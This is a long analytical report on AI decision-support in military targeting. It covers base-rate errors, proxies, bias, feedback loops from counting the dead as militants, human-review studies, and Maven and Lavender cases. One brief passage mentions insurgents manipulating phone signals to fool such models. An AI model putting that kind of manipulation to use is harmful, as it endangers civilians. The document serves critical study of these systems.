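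The number of examples matters too, and SKYNET's analysts had only seven known couriers. Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* quotes Patrick Ball, who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, on how few "known terrorists" there were to train and test the model. He said that if the agency had tested the model on the records it trained on, its estimate was "ridiculously optimistic". For the couriers, the agency avoided this by training the model without each one in turn, then testing it on that courier. But the slide describing the test, in the copy published by the digital rights group EFF (2015), mentions holding out only couriers. If the analysts also trained the model on the random phones they used to count false alarms, it had already been trained to treat those phones as innocent, and it would have raised false alarms more often on other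 people's phones.

### Proxies

Phone records don't list membership of an armed group, so a model has to rely on proxies, which are things that tend to go with membership, such as travel. Suppose that 60% of fighters and 1% of civilians in the invented territory make a certain overnight journey each month. The journey is 60 times as common among fighters, but 94% of the travellers are civilians, because 600 fighters and 9,990 civilians make it.

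Kinship is worse because it produces several signs at once. Two brothers may live in the same house, use the same phone mast, borrow each other's handsets and know the same people. If one joins the insurgents, the other will resemble a fighter on all of these measures, and a model that adds them up will count the fact that they are brothers four or five times. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), by Viveros Álvarez, a lawyer who sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, gives the example of a system that links people to enemy fighters because they went to the same school or have an acquaintance in common. The example describes how such a system could go wrong, not a documented strike.

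Some people resemble fighters because of their jobs, as the Al Jazeera journalist Ahmad Zaidan resembled a courier. A lorry driver or travelling doctor in the same region would move in similar ways, so more data on their movements will not distinguish them from couriers. An analyst needs other evidence, such as what the lorry was carrying.

Other systems look for unusual behaviour instead of resemblance to known militants. Privacy International describes military systems that continuously watch whole populations for departures from what somebody has labelled "normal". War makes many civilians behave unusually. Families who have fled their homes sleep somewhere new and call relatives they had not called in years, and civilians who fear surveillance switch off their phones, which SKYNET's analysts counted as suspicious.

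### Minorities and thin data

A single false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 100,000 people in the invented territory belong to a minority whose language, names and faces are scarce in the training data, and that the system wrongly flags 4% of them and 0.11% of the majority. The overall rate is still the official 0.5%, but about four in five of the civilians on the list now belong to the minority, which makes up a tenth of the population.

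Face recognition error rates for some groups can be hundreds of times higher than for the dominant group, according to *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian Army's research centre. Those figures come from civilian uses of the technology. The disparity matters more in counterinsurgency because many armed groups draw their recruits from a minority, so the army may be using the software on the people for whom it is least reliable.

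Viveros Álvarez warns that biased data may lead a system to treat all civilian men as combatants. Most fighters in most insurgencies are men, so sex is a statistically valid signal. But using it raises every man's score, and a man near the cutoff may end up on the list just because he is male.

Engineers could find many of these faults by testing, but only if the test conditions resemble those of the war. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that no dataset can cover every feature of a battlefield where civilians are constantly moving, and that developers have often cut testing short to deploy sooner. A model tested in one province may do much worse in the next if people there own fewer phones and share them more.

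### Insurgents adapt and civilians do not

Fighters who learn that the army tracks SIM cards can stop carrying them. Suppose enough of them do so that the system finds only 40% of fighters instead of 80%. It then flags 400 fighters and the same 4,995 civilians as before, so its precision, the share of flagged people who are fighters, falls from 14% to about 7%. Civilians don't know which habits look suspicious, and most couldn't change them if they did. Traders, for example, have to travel for work.

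Insurgents can also try to cause errors. Dorsey and Moffett, in their Lieber Institute article, mention adversaries who manipulate signals to escape detection or trigger false positives, but they don't describe a case. This would not take much technical skill, since a fighter could sell his old handset in a market or leave a phone running in a house he wants the army to hit.

Retraining the model on recent cases is the obvious remedy, but it is difficult because the newest confirmed fighters are the ones the army managed to catch, often because they were careless. Careful fighters are missing from the data, so each round of retraining may make the model better at finding careless ones. It is hard to say how fast this happens in a real insurgency because the armies that could measure it keep their results secret.

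### When the dead count as militants

An army could learn from mistaking civilians for fighters if it recorded those mistakes. The Obama administration reportedly counted unidentified military-age men as combatants, which would have hidden many such mistakes.

Suppose that the army kills 100 people from its list, 14 of them fighters and 86 civilians, and that 60 of the civilians are men whom nobody manages to clear. If the army counts those men as militants, its official tally is 74 militants out of 100, and the programme appears to be right about three times in four. If engineers then add the 74 to the training data as confirmed militants, 60 of those labels (81%) are wrong. The next model will seem to have improved when engineers test it against the updated records.

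Putting people back in charge of the labelling may not undo the damage. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its kind of error after the AI was removed, including on ambiguous images. If an analyst has spent a year approving a system's flags, their memory and instinct may be a poor guide to whether those flags were right.

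### Does a human check solve the problem?

Armies answer most of these objections by saying that a person checks every flag. A good enough reviewer would solve the problem, so this answer is worth testing properly.

If reviewers check all 5,795 names, keep every real fighter and remove half of the civilians, about 2,500 civilians remain alongside the 800 fighters. The share of fighters on the list rises from 14% to about 24%. For fighters to outnumber civilians, the reviewers would have to remove more than 84% of the civilians, and for the list to be 90% correct, about 98%, even if they never rejected a real fighter by mistake.

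General scepticism does not help, because a reviewer who rejects half the names at random removes half the fighters along with half the civilians, and precision stays at 14%. Review helps only if the reviewer can tell fighters from civilians. This is why *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people use AI, calls for measuring both how often people catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone. Most experiments on military decision-making measure only part of this.

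*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. In most rounds, participants then received advice, which the survey attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly too wary of it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

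Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much heavier reliance. Participants saw eight pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each place as holding enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, agreed or disagreed with them at random. They answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their judgement in 58% of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 participants, and in 67% in an online one with 423. In the disagreement rounds of the online experiment, accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

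The participants' average confidence in their own first answers was about 55%, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than they were. If it had been better, they would have been right to defer to it. But they had no evidence that it was, and they couldn't discover their mistake during the task because nobody told them whether their answers were right. The participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task did not resemble real military identification. But an analyst who approves a phone score often has no way to find out whether it was right either.

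Newer experiments with soldiers and cadets are more reassuring. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. In rounds where participants could check the answer against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, and civilians 9.0%. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the modelled chance of a switch was about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been through extensive trials.

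Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. They call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. The figure probably overstates the reluctance. They describe selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their totals are close to the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice. If they counted all those rounds, a participant who answered correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as averse.

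The largest of these studies, and the closest to real targeting, used a detailed replica of a working military decision-support system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract reproduced in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians would die. The study found no automation bias. Shereshevsky complains, with some justice, that legal scholars have repeated the claim about rubber-stamping so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence from the battlefield.

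That is real evidence against the simple view that soldiers believe whatever the screen tells them, but it doesn't show whether the officers could pick out the wrong targets. They could trust software less than a colleague and still trust both too much. An officer who approved 60% of the colleague's targets and 50% of the machine's, whatever their merits, would not be screening out mistakes. When the researchers gave participants more detailed information, the gap between human and machine disappeared, but more willingness to approve is an improvement only if the recommendations are right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites an earlier experiment in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its advice whether or not it was correct.

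Labels on a video screen seem to matter less than scores. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short clips of a person approaching a patrol and asked them to decide whether to shoot. In some clips, an AI label identified the object in the person's hand, sometimes wrongly. Neither correct nor wrong labels made a significant difference, even when the researchers blurred the footage for the last 27 cadets, though a group that small could easily conceal a modest effect. In the clear clips, the statistical model estimated a 94% chance of a correct decision about a man in military clothing who held a rifle, but only 32% when the same man held a camera. Blurring the clips lowered the figure for the man with the camera to 20%. Cadets therefore mostly chose to shoot him, and correct labels did not prevent this.

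Much of the disagreement between these results comes from how well participants could check the evidence themselves. Cadets who could compare a wing with a diagram usually kept their answers, while people who had seen a symbol for less than a second changed theirs. Expertise also seems to matter. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not, and all four used specialists doing tasks from their own field. Many participants in the other studies were online workers with little reason to be careful. A trained analyst with time and access to the original intercepts should therefore do much better than Holbrook's volunteers, but one who has only a score and a summary is in a position much more like theirs.

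People have died both when operators relied too heavily on automated systems and when they overrode them. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which a fault in the Patriot missile system's automated identification and a habit of relying on its automatic settings contributed to three deaths. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew overrode their combat system, which had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner.

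### What reviewers are up against

Reviewers in laboratory studies handle about a dozen cases and see everything relevant to them. Three analysts would need most of a year to spend an hour on each of the 5,795 names. Finding Zarqawi took 600 hours of surveillance, and the same effort for every name would take about 3.5 million hours. Armies buy targeting software partly to avoid this much work, and it produces names far faster than people do. Shereshevsky illustrates the difference with a human process that finds a hundred targets in a year and an AI system that produces fifty in a day. How long Israeli officers spent on each name in Gaza is disputed.

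The reviewer also sees only what the software has passed on. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence publication, distinguishes automation bias from a "triage trap". In automation bias, a commander has several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In a triage trap, the system has already discarded the alternatives, so an officer can weigh the evidence carefully and never learn that another man used the same phone. Experiments that present one case and one recommendation can't detect this failure. Senior officers can also not know where a finding came from. In Israel, the NZ Herald reported, intelligence reports for leaders did not show how analysts or software had arrived at their findings.

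Reviewers also get little feedback. People tend to monitor a machine less closely when it is reliably accurate, according to a research review cited by Kahn and colleagues. A reviewer who learned that six in seven flags were wrong would soon stop trusting them. But if the army counts most of the dead as militants, the system appears to be nearly always right, and the reviewer checks its flags less closely.

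Some working habits make human review more genuine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several, including having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, asking for written reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and auditing a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping. The first is sensible but doesn't solve the problem, since Holbrook's participants all committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, and most of them still changed it. The list also includes keeping the workload low enough for people to think, which is probably the hardest habit for an army at war to accept.

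### Measuring the real error rate

An army could check the accuracy of its list with a small study. Investigators would draw 200 of the 5,795 names at random and look into each one using evidence the software had not used. If 14% of the people on the list were fighters, they would find about 28 in the sample, with a margin of error of roughly five percentage points either way. That is easily enough to tell a mostly wrong list from a mostly right one. They would have to do this before anyone acted on the names, and again whenever the engineers changed the model or the insurgency grew or shrank.

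Counting the fighters the system missed is much harder. In the example, there are 200 of them among the more than 994,000 people the software did not flag, and a random check of 1,000 of those people would most likely find none. An army can get a rough figure by waiting until it identifies fighters in some other way, such as when they surrender, and then looking up the scores the system had given them.

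Reviewers need testing too. Supervisors could slip files on known civilians and known fighters into the daily queue and record what happened to each, as airports do when they send dummy weapons through the scanners. After a strike, investigators would have to sort the dead into fighters, civilians and unknown, and publish the unknown as a separate number. Arrests give better evidence than strikes because investigators can question a prisoner and check his story. Erbacher advises computer security teams to study false positives as closely as real attacks. That advice would suit an army too, since tracing each wrong name can show which proxy or bad record put it on the list.

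Armies rarely publish such figures. Viveros Álvarez notes that they often withhold details of their systems, including the training data, on grounds of national security. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because insurgents could use a list of the model's signals to avoid detection, and the share of fighters it misses to judge how safe they are. The precision of a target list would be much less useful to them but very useful to lawyers for a dead man's family, which may better explain why armies keep it secret.

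The rules do not always require testing, either. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that recommends targets to a person. They say such software has escaped much scrutiny because officials assume that the person's involvement is a sufficient safeguard. Published figures on how often the person catches a mistake would make that assumption easier to accept.

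When officials do quote a figure, their choice of figure matters a great deal. A spokesman could honestly call the invented system 99.5% accurate, because it classifies that share of the population correctly. But a system that flagged nobody would be 99.9% accurate, because only 0.1% of the population are fighters.

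## Where has AI helped choose targets for strikes against armed groups?

The two best-documented cases are the United States, which has used Project Maven software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia since December 2017, and Israel, which has used several systems in Gaza. Maven began by marking people and vehicles in drone video, so an operator could check a mark by looking at the picture. Israel's Lavender reportedly scores people on how much they resemble known militants, and an officer cannot tell from a person's photograph whether the score is right.

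Showing that AI helped choose a target requires evidence that software picked out the person, vehicle or building before the attack. A drone strike alone is not enough. Ethiopia, Mali and Nigeria have all flown armed drones against rebels or insurgents, but a crew can fly one to a house that an informer pointed out. Evidence of AI's role is hard to get even in the United States. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that Maven's budget is classified and that the project has for years been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests.

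### Project Maven

Much of what outsiders know about Maven's early years comes from a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reviewed by Kraus and based on hundreds of interviews. Its central figure is Drew Cukor, a US Marine colonel. In Afghanistan in 2001, he kept the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel and drew their connections in PowerPoint. Years later, at the Pentagon, he proposed using AI to go through drone video. A colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage, and the demonstration put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, approved the project in April 2017 and wanted it in the field by the end of the year.

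Cukor's team met that deadline. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the software reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in the same month (Shabibi 2026). In Somalia, the team installed it at Baledogle, an airbase that housed US special forces. Engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars. Manson adds that the operational risks of getting things wrong were lower there. This was presumably true only for the Pentagon, since mistakes could harm Somali civilians as much as Iraqi ones.

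The special forces at the base at first found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes spot people and vehicles. During one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, Kraus reports, more than half of its detections were wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's version of Shabibi's investigation, gives Manson's figures for the accuracy of the first models, which was below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions and at times below 10%.

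Those numbers are less worrying for this kind of tool than they sound. If the software marks a rock as a person, the operator glances at the video, ignores the mark and loses only a moment. If it misses a person, the operators are no worse off than without it, unless they have stopped watching for themselves. It is more worrying when the software correctly detects something and people then misidentify it.

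### A van near Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hiding place of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in a compound near the village of Barisha in north-western Syria. Baghdadi blew himself up. A few hundred metres away, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a farm worker, was on his way home from an olive press in a van with two friends, the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Most American surveillance was pointed at the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human watchers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack.

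The American broadcaster NPR sued to get a redacted copy of the military's report on the incident and described it in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). According to the report, at 11:26 pm the troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had engaged combatants moments before. The van turned towards the compound, with American soldiers 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres without anyone trying to stop it. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road about 15 metres in front of it. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on the unlit road. The Americans hit the van, then fired again at the men as they fled. Both cousins died. Barakat lost his right hand, and surgeons later amputated part of the arm.

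Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, cleared its troops. NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) gives its spokesman's reasons. He said that after the warning shots the van accelerated towards the helicopter, and the men then ran towards the compound without raising their hands. The military called this hostile intent and classified the men as enemy combatants, although they had not fired and it found no evidence that they had weapons. The soldiers' fear is understandable, because an unknown vehicle driving towards a raid at night could be a car bomb. Dana Pittard, a retired general who had helped lead the war against Islamic State, thought the soldiers were justified in protecting themselves. He also thought the driver's reaction was natural, since someone who sees a shot in the dark may well accelerate and keep going.

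Successive documents weakened the rest of the military's case. According to early reports, shots had come from the van at US helicopters, but an official wrote in a 2020 email that no one had fired from it. A pilot took secondary explosions as a sign of weapons on board, but investigators could not establish what had exploded. An analyst recommended a short top-secret annex setting out the intelligence that the men were fighters, if there was any. Central Command told NPR in 2023 that it had no record of anyone producing one. Central Command's investigators never spoke to Barakat. The Zomia Center, a nonprofit that represents victims of strikes, has receipts showing that he was carrying olives to a press in the days before the strike.

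The reviewers also treated the claim as weaker because photographs of the burnt-out van had no metadata, the embedded record of when and where a picture was taken. Social media sites remove this data automatically. According to Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, Airwars had gone through 1,300 earlier US assessments and apparently found none that asked for it. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's reporting, and Shabibi says it never released the results.

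The claim that Maven detected the van first rests on Manson's book, as NPR's reports do not mention the software. If she is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road that people had missed. Soldiers, not the software, decided that its passengers were hostile.

The AI may have contributed to the deaths. An alert during a raid gives a commander one more thing to deal with immediately, and this one concerned a van that nobody had been watching. Without the alert, the van might have turned off, or it might have run into the soldiers at closer range with the same result. If it had carried a bomb, the alert would have saved American lives. Earlier warning helps the people in a vehicle only if the soldiers use the extra time to find out who they are. According to the report, about a minute passed between the sighting and the shots, and all the Americans did in that time to question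 the driver was fire in front of him.

### Somalia before and after Maven

One strike can't show whether Maven made American targeting better or worse overall, so Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia from the two years before December 2017 with those from the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, and its death figures are the lowest numbers that the records support.

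| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths rose mainly because there were more strikes, and partly because each strike killed more civilians on average. If the average toll per strike had not changed, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The greater number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for about 19. Shabibi notes that a programme that aims to find more targets faster would be expected to lead to more strikes.

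The apparent increase in harm per strike is uncertain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With samples this small, a gap of that size would appear by chance roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk to civilians had not changed. Deaths per strike are an even less reliable measure, because one strike on a crowded house can shift the average.

The larger problem is that the Trump administration changed the rules for strikes at nearly the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, it declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and loosened the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could produce more strikes and more civilian deaths without AI.

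Comparing strikes before and after December 2017 doesn't separate the effect of Maven from that of the looser rules. Some of the earlier strikes took place under the looser rules, which were already in force by then, and some of the later ones took place without Maven, because operators in Somalia disconnected it at first. The Pentagon seldom discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't tell them apart. The Intercept itself says it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

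Part of the change could also come from differences in how casualty reports were collected. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, and the two organisations may have searched differently. The same page puts civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007 at between 91 and 167. The two minimums in the 2026 comparison already add up to 104 over four years, so Shabibi presumably counted some strikes that are harder to attribute to the United States, or used later records.

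Shabibi makes a narrower point that still holds. Supporters say that AI targeting reduces harm to civilians, but the Somali record provides no evidence of this. Strictly, it doesn't disprove the claim either, since the toll under the new rules might have been higher without Maven. Palantir, which built Maven's main software platform, replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". That would be more persuasive if the Pentagon identified which strikes used the software and published the harm from strikes with and without it, so that analysts could compare strikes made in the same months under the same rules.

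In 2025, US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). It carried out 124 strikes in Somalia that year. The previous record was 63, in 2019 (DeCamp, *US Bombs Somalia for 81st Time This Year*, 2026). Even the figures it used to publish were hard to believe. As of February 2020, it had admitted to two civilian casualties in more than a decade of attacks (The Intercept, 2020).

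### "No way of knowing"

The Pentagon once said that Maven had helped with a particular set of strikes. On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, after a drone killed three troops at an American base in Jordan. The targets belonged to Iran-backed militias, some of them partly integrated into the Iraqi state. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped identify the targets.

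One of the missiles hit a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, had stepped out of his house after hearing noise overhead and was standing a few metres from the car. His brother identified his remains. The US military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent the family a short condolence letter. The family told Airwars it received no payment. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) suggests, based on Moore's statement, that this was the first time any military had acknowledged such a death.

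Central Command gave Airwars contradictory answers. It said an investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described. If it could not tell which strikes used AI, it could hardly rule AI out for this one. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht, concluded in The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) that the military was not keeping records that would let it trace the intelligence behind a target.

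No public evidence suggests that the software mistook al-Rawi for a fighter. He was a bystander, and Central Command says it found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of likely harm to civilians. The car may have been what the Americans thought it was. But US officials told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30% in some conditions, and Airwars lists the desert of western Iraq among the places where it performs poorly. The records should quickly show whether a Maven detection led anyone to that car.

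Maven's defenders have a good case that software able to detect hidden people could also detect civilians, including children, and so help prevent their deaths. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, a US drone killed ten Afghan civilians in a strike that did not involve Maven. A member of the Maven team later wrote on LinkedIn that the ten would be alive if the project had not been delayed. He blamed Google, which had let its Maven contract lapse after employees protested in 2018. Larry Lewis, who led several Pentagon studies of civilian casualties, told NPR that for 20 years American troops have killed many civilians they mistook for threats.

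A Google engineer who opposed the contract complained to Manson that people who say AI will save lives never specify how. Kraus reasonably answers that software can notice civilians and warning signs that people miss. But he adds that cheaper targeting may also tempt leaders to order more strikes, including where civilians are at risk, and he considers the net effect unclear. The Somali figures are at least consistent with his worry about more strikes.

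Speed raises the same difficulty. The software has improved since 2017, and the military now uses it on a much larger scale than in the early trials. Frank Whitworth, the admiral who then ran the agency that had taken over much of Maven, said that it could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, choosing and dismissing targets. He also said that a team of 20 had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions in an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds. That may be plenty of time to confirm that a vehicle is a tank, but it would not have been enough to find out that Barakat was coming home from work.

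### Israel's systems in Gaza

Israel publicized its use of AI targeting well before critics did. After an eleven-day campaign in Gaza in May 2021, the Israeli military said it had fought the world's "first AI war". Lahmann (2025), in *Self-determination in the age of algorithmic warfare*, quotes a senior intelligence officer who called AI "a key component and power multiplier". The military described platforms that combined intercepts, imagery, informers' reports and location data to recommend targets in real time. It later said that balloons and drones watched all of Gaza constantly, and that producing new targets now took a month instead of years.

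On 7 October 2023 Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,139 people and taking around 250 hostages. Israel's response was on a much larger scale than anything in 2021. Journalists have described three systems behind it. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, dozens in a day according to Common Dreams, an American news site. Lavender marks people as potential targets. "Where's Daddy?" tracks people Lavender has marked, according to The Conversation's summary of the reports, and alerts operators when they come home.

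Most of the detail comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had used these tools. They spoke anonymously to Yuval Abraham, whose investigation, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), appeared in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. The Guardian also reported their accounts, which Fortune (2024) noted it could not verify. Six people are too few to represent an army, and those who talk to investigative reporters may be the unhappy ones. But they had first-hand knowledge, and not all of them condemned the system. One told the Guardian that the machine was more reliable than soldiers who had lost people on 7 October, according to the Israeli news site Ynet.

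According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. At one point in the first weeks of the war it listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and +972 Magazine reported that the army relied on it almost completely during that time. Low-ranking members made up most of the list. Officers had sweeping approval to adopt the list and did not have to check why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, and that he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

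They also said that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. That figure must be close to the share of the list that was wrong, which would be about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it. It cannot be the false-positive rate, because 10% of Gaza's roughly one million adults would be 100,000 people, nearly three times the whole list.

A 10% error rate would be impressive compared with the roughly 86% of the invented system described earlier. It is not absurd, because Gaza had far more fighters per head than most territories, which makes an accurate list easier to produce. But it implies that at least 33,300 of the people listed belonged to the two groups, and anyone with a good estimate of the groups' armed strength could test that. The rate also depends on what the army counted as an error. Fortune reports that the data behind Lavender included some civil defence workers, who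 are rescuers and firefighters. If the army defined militants that loosely, it could have counted a wrongly listed firefighter as a correct identification. The officers also said that the system sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group, or none.

Officers can't have corrected many errors in twenty seconds a name. At that pace, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or a little over five working weeks. Checking that a target is male might catch a phone that had passed from a suspect to his wife, but it would let through every man the software had wrongly flagged. Longreads (2024), which excerpted the investigation, highlights the phrase "rubber stamp", which the officers used to describe their role.

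The officers said that the army then attacked many of these people at home, usually at night with their families present. One told +972 that it was "much easier" to bomb a family home, in a passage reproduced by the news distribution service Nordot. The rules reportedly allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant, but nobody has published the average number killed. If the man was one of the estimated 3,700 people wrongly flagged, his family died for no military advantage, and the officer applying the limit would not have known.

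### The army's account

The Israeli military rejects "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people, Opinio Juris reports. It says Lavender is only a database, and it told the Guardian that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition. Nover notes in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender exists.

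That is hard to reconcile with the tool for "finding new terrorists" that Unit 8200's own head of AI described, since a table of known militants does not find new ones. There may be an innocent explanation. For instance, the scoring tool and the database may be separate software that the journalists' sources called by the same name. The military could settle the question by saying what software produces the scores, but it has not done so.

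The two accounts of human checking are easier to reconcile. The army describes what its directives require, and the officers describe what they did in the first weeks, when commanders wanted targets and most of the people named were junior. An army can require every analyst to examine the target while an officer spends only 20 seconds on it. Deciding between the two accounts would require the logs for a sample of strikes, showing what the analyst opened and for how long.

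Evidence published since then has made the question less clear, and it does not include such a log. The Israeli personnel in Shereshevsky's experiments were warier of software than of human intelligence officers, but they did not have thousands of names to review or a commander asking for more.

In *Will Israel's Algorithmic Counter-Insurgency Proliferate to the West?* (War on the Rocks, 2025), Muhanad Seloom, who teaches security studies in Doha, draws on the +972 testimony to argue that the systems reduce review to box-ticking. He also thinks that permissive rules did much of the damage, and that software multiplied the number of strikes made under them. Israel carried out 15,000 strikes in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. Seloom says that with strict rules and sound data, AI could raise standards by requiring more evidence before a target is nominated.

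For comparison, Seloom cites older wars in which people chose the targets and many civilians still died. In Israel's 2008–09 campaign in Gaza, 773 of about 1,400 Palestinian dead were civilians, or 55%. In 2014 the figure was 1,462 of 2,251, or 65%. Lahmann gives UN figures for the 2021 "AI war" of 128 civilians among around 245 dead, or 52%. The civilian share therefore appears slightly lower in the first campaign with AI at its centre than in the two before it, but that campaign was short and fought from the air, while the others included ground invasions. The war that began in 2023 can't be compared in this way because the number of civilians among the Palestinian dead is disputed. Seloom puts the total at more than 67,000 by October 2025.

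Lahmann makes a different objection, which would hold even if Lavender were accurate. The law requires an army to verify its targets, and verification needs data, so the law itself can be used to justify watching everyone in Gaza and the West Bank all the time. He writes that the systems also look for "anomalous" behaviour as well as known suspects, and that people who know this will be afraid to do anything out of the ordinary, including organising politically. Armies in other wars could make the same argument about verification, and they would have a point, because striking without data is worse. But the 20 seconds reportedly spent checking each Lavender target gives reason to doubt that the Israeli army uses the data it collects to verify targets.

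The table separates what governments have acknowledged from what journalists and researchers have reported on good evidence.

| Case | Officially confirmed | Credibly reported | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven in Somalia | 124 US strikes in 2025 | Software fielded from December 2017 and at first disconnected | Which strikes used it |
| Barisha, 2019 | US forces killed two men and called them combatants | Maven spotted the van before people did | What the second review found |
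| Al-Qaim, 2024 | US forces killed al-Rawi by mistake; AI helped to find targets that night | Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in some conditions | Whether AI picked out the car |
| The Gospel | Israel said in 2021 that AI recommended targets | It proposes dozens of buildings a day | How many of its proposals Israel bombed |
| Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" | A database for cross-referencing intelligence | Up to 37,000 people marked, about 10% wrongly; alerts when they went home | How many people died because of a wrong score |

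## How is AI used to find and arrest people in internal security operations?

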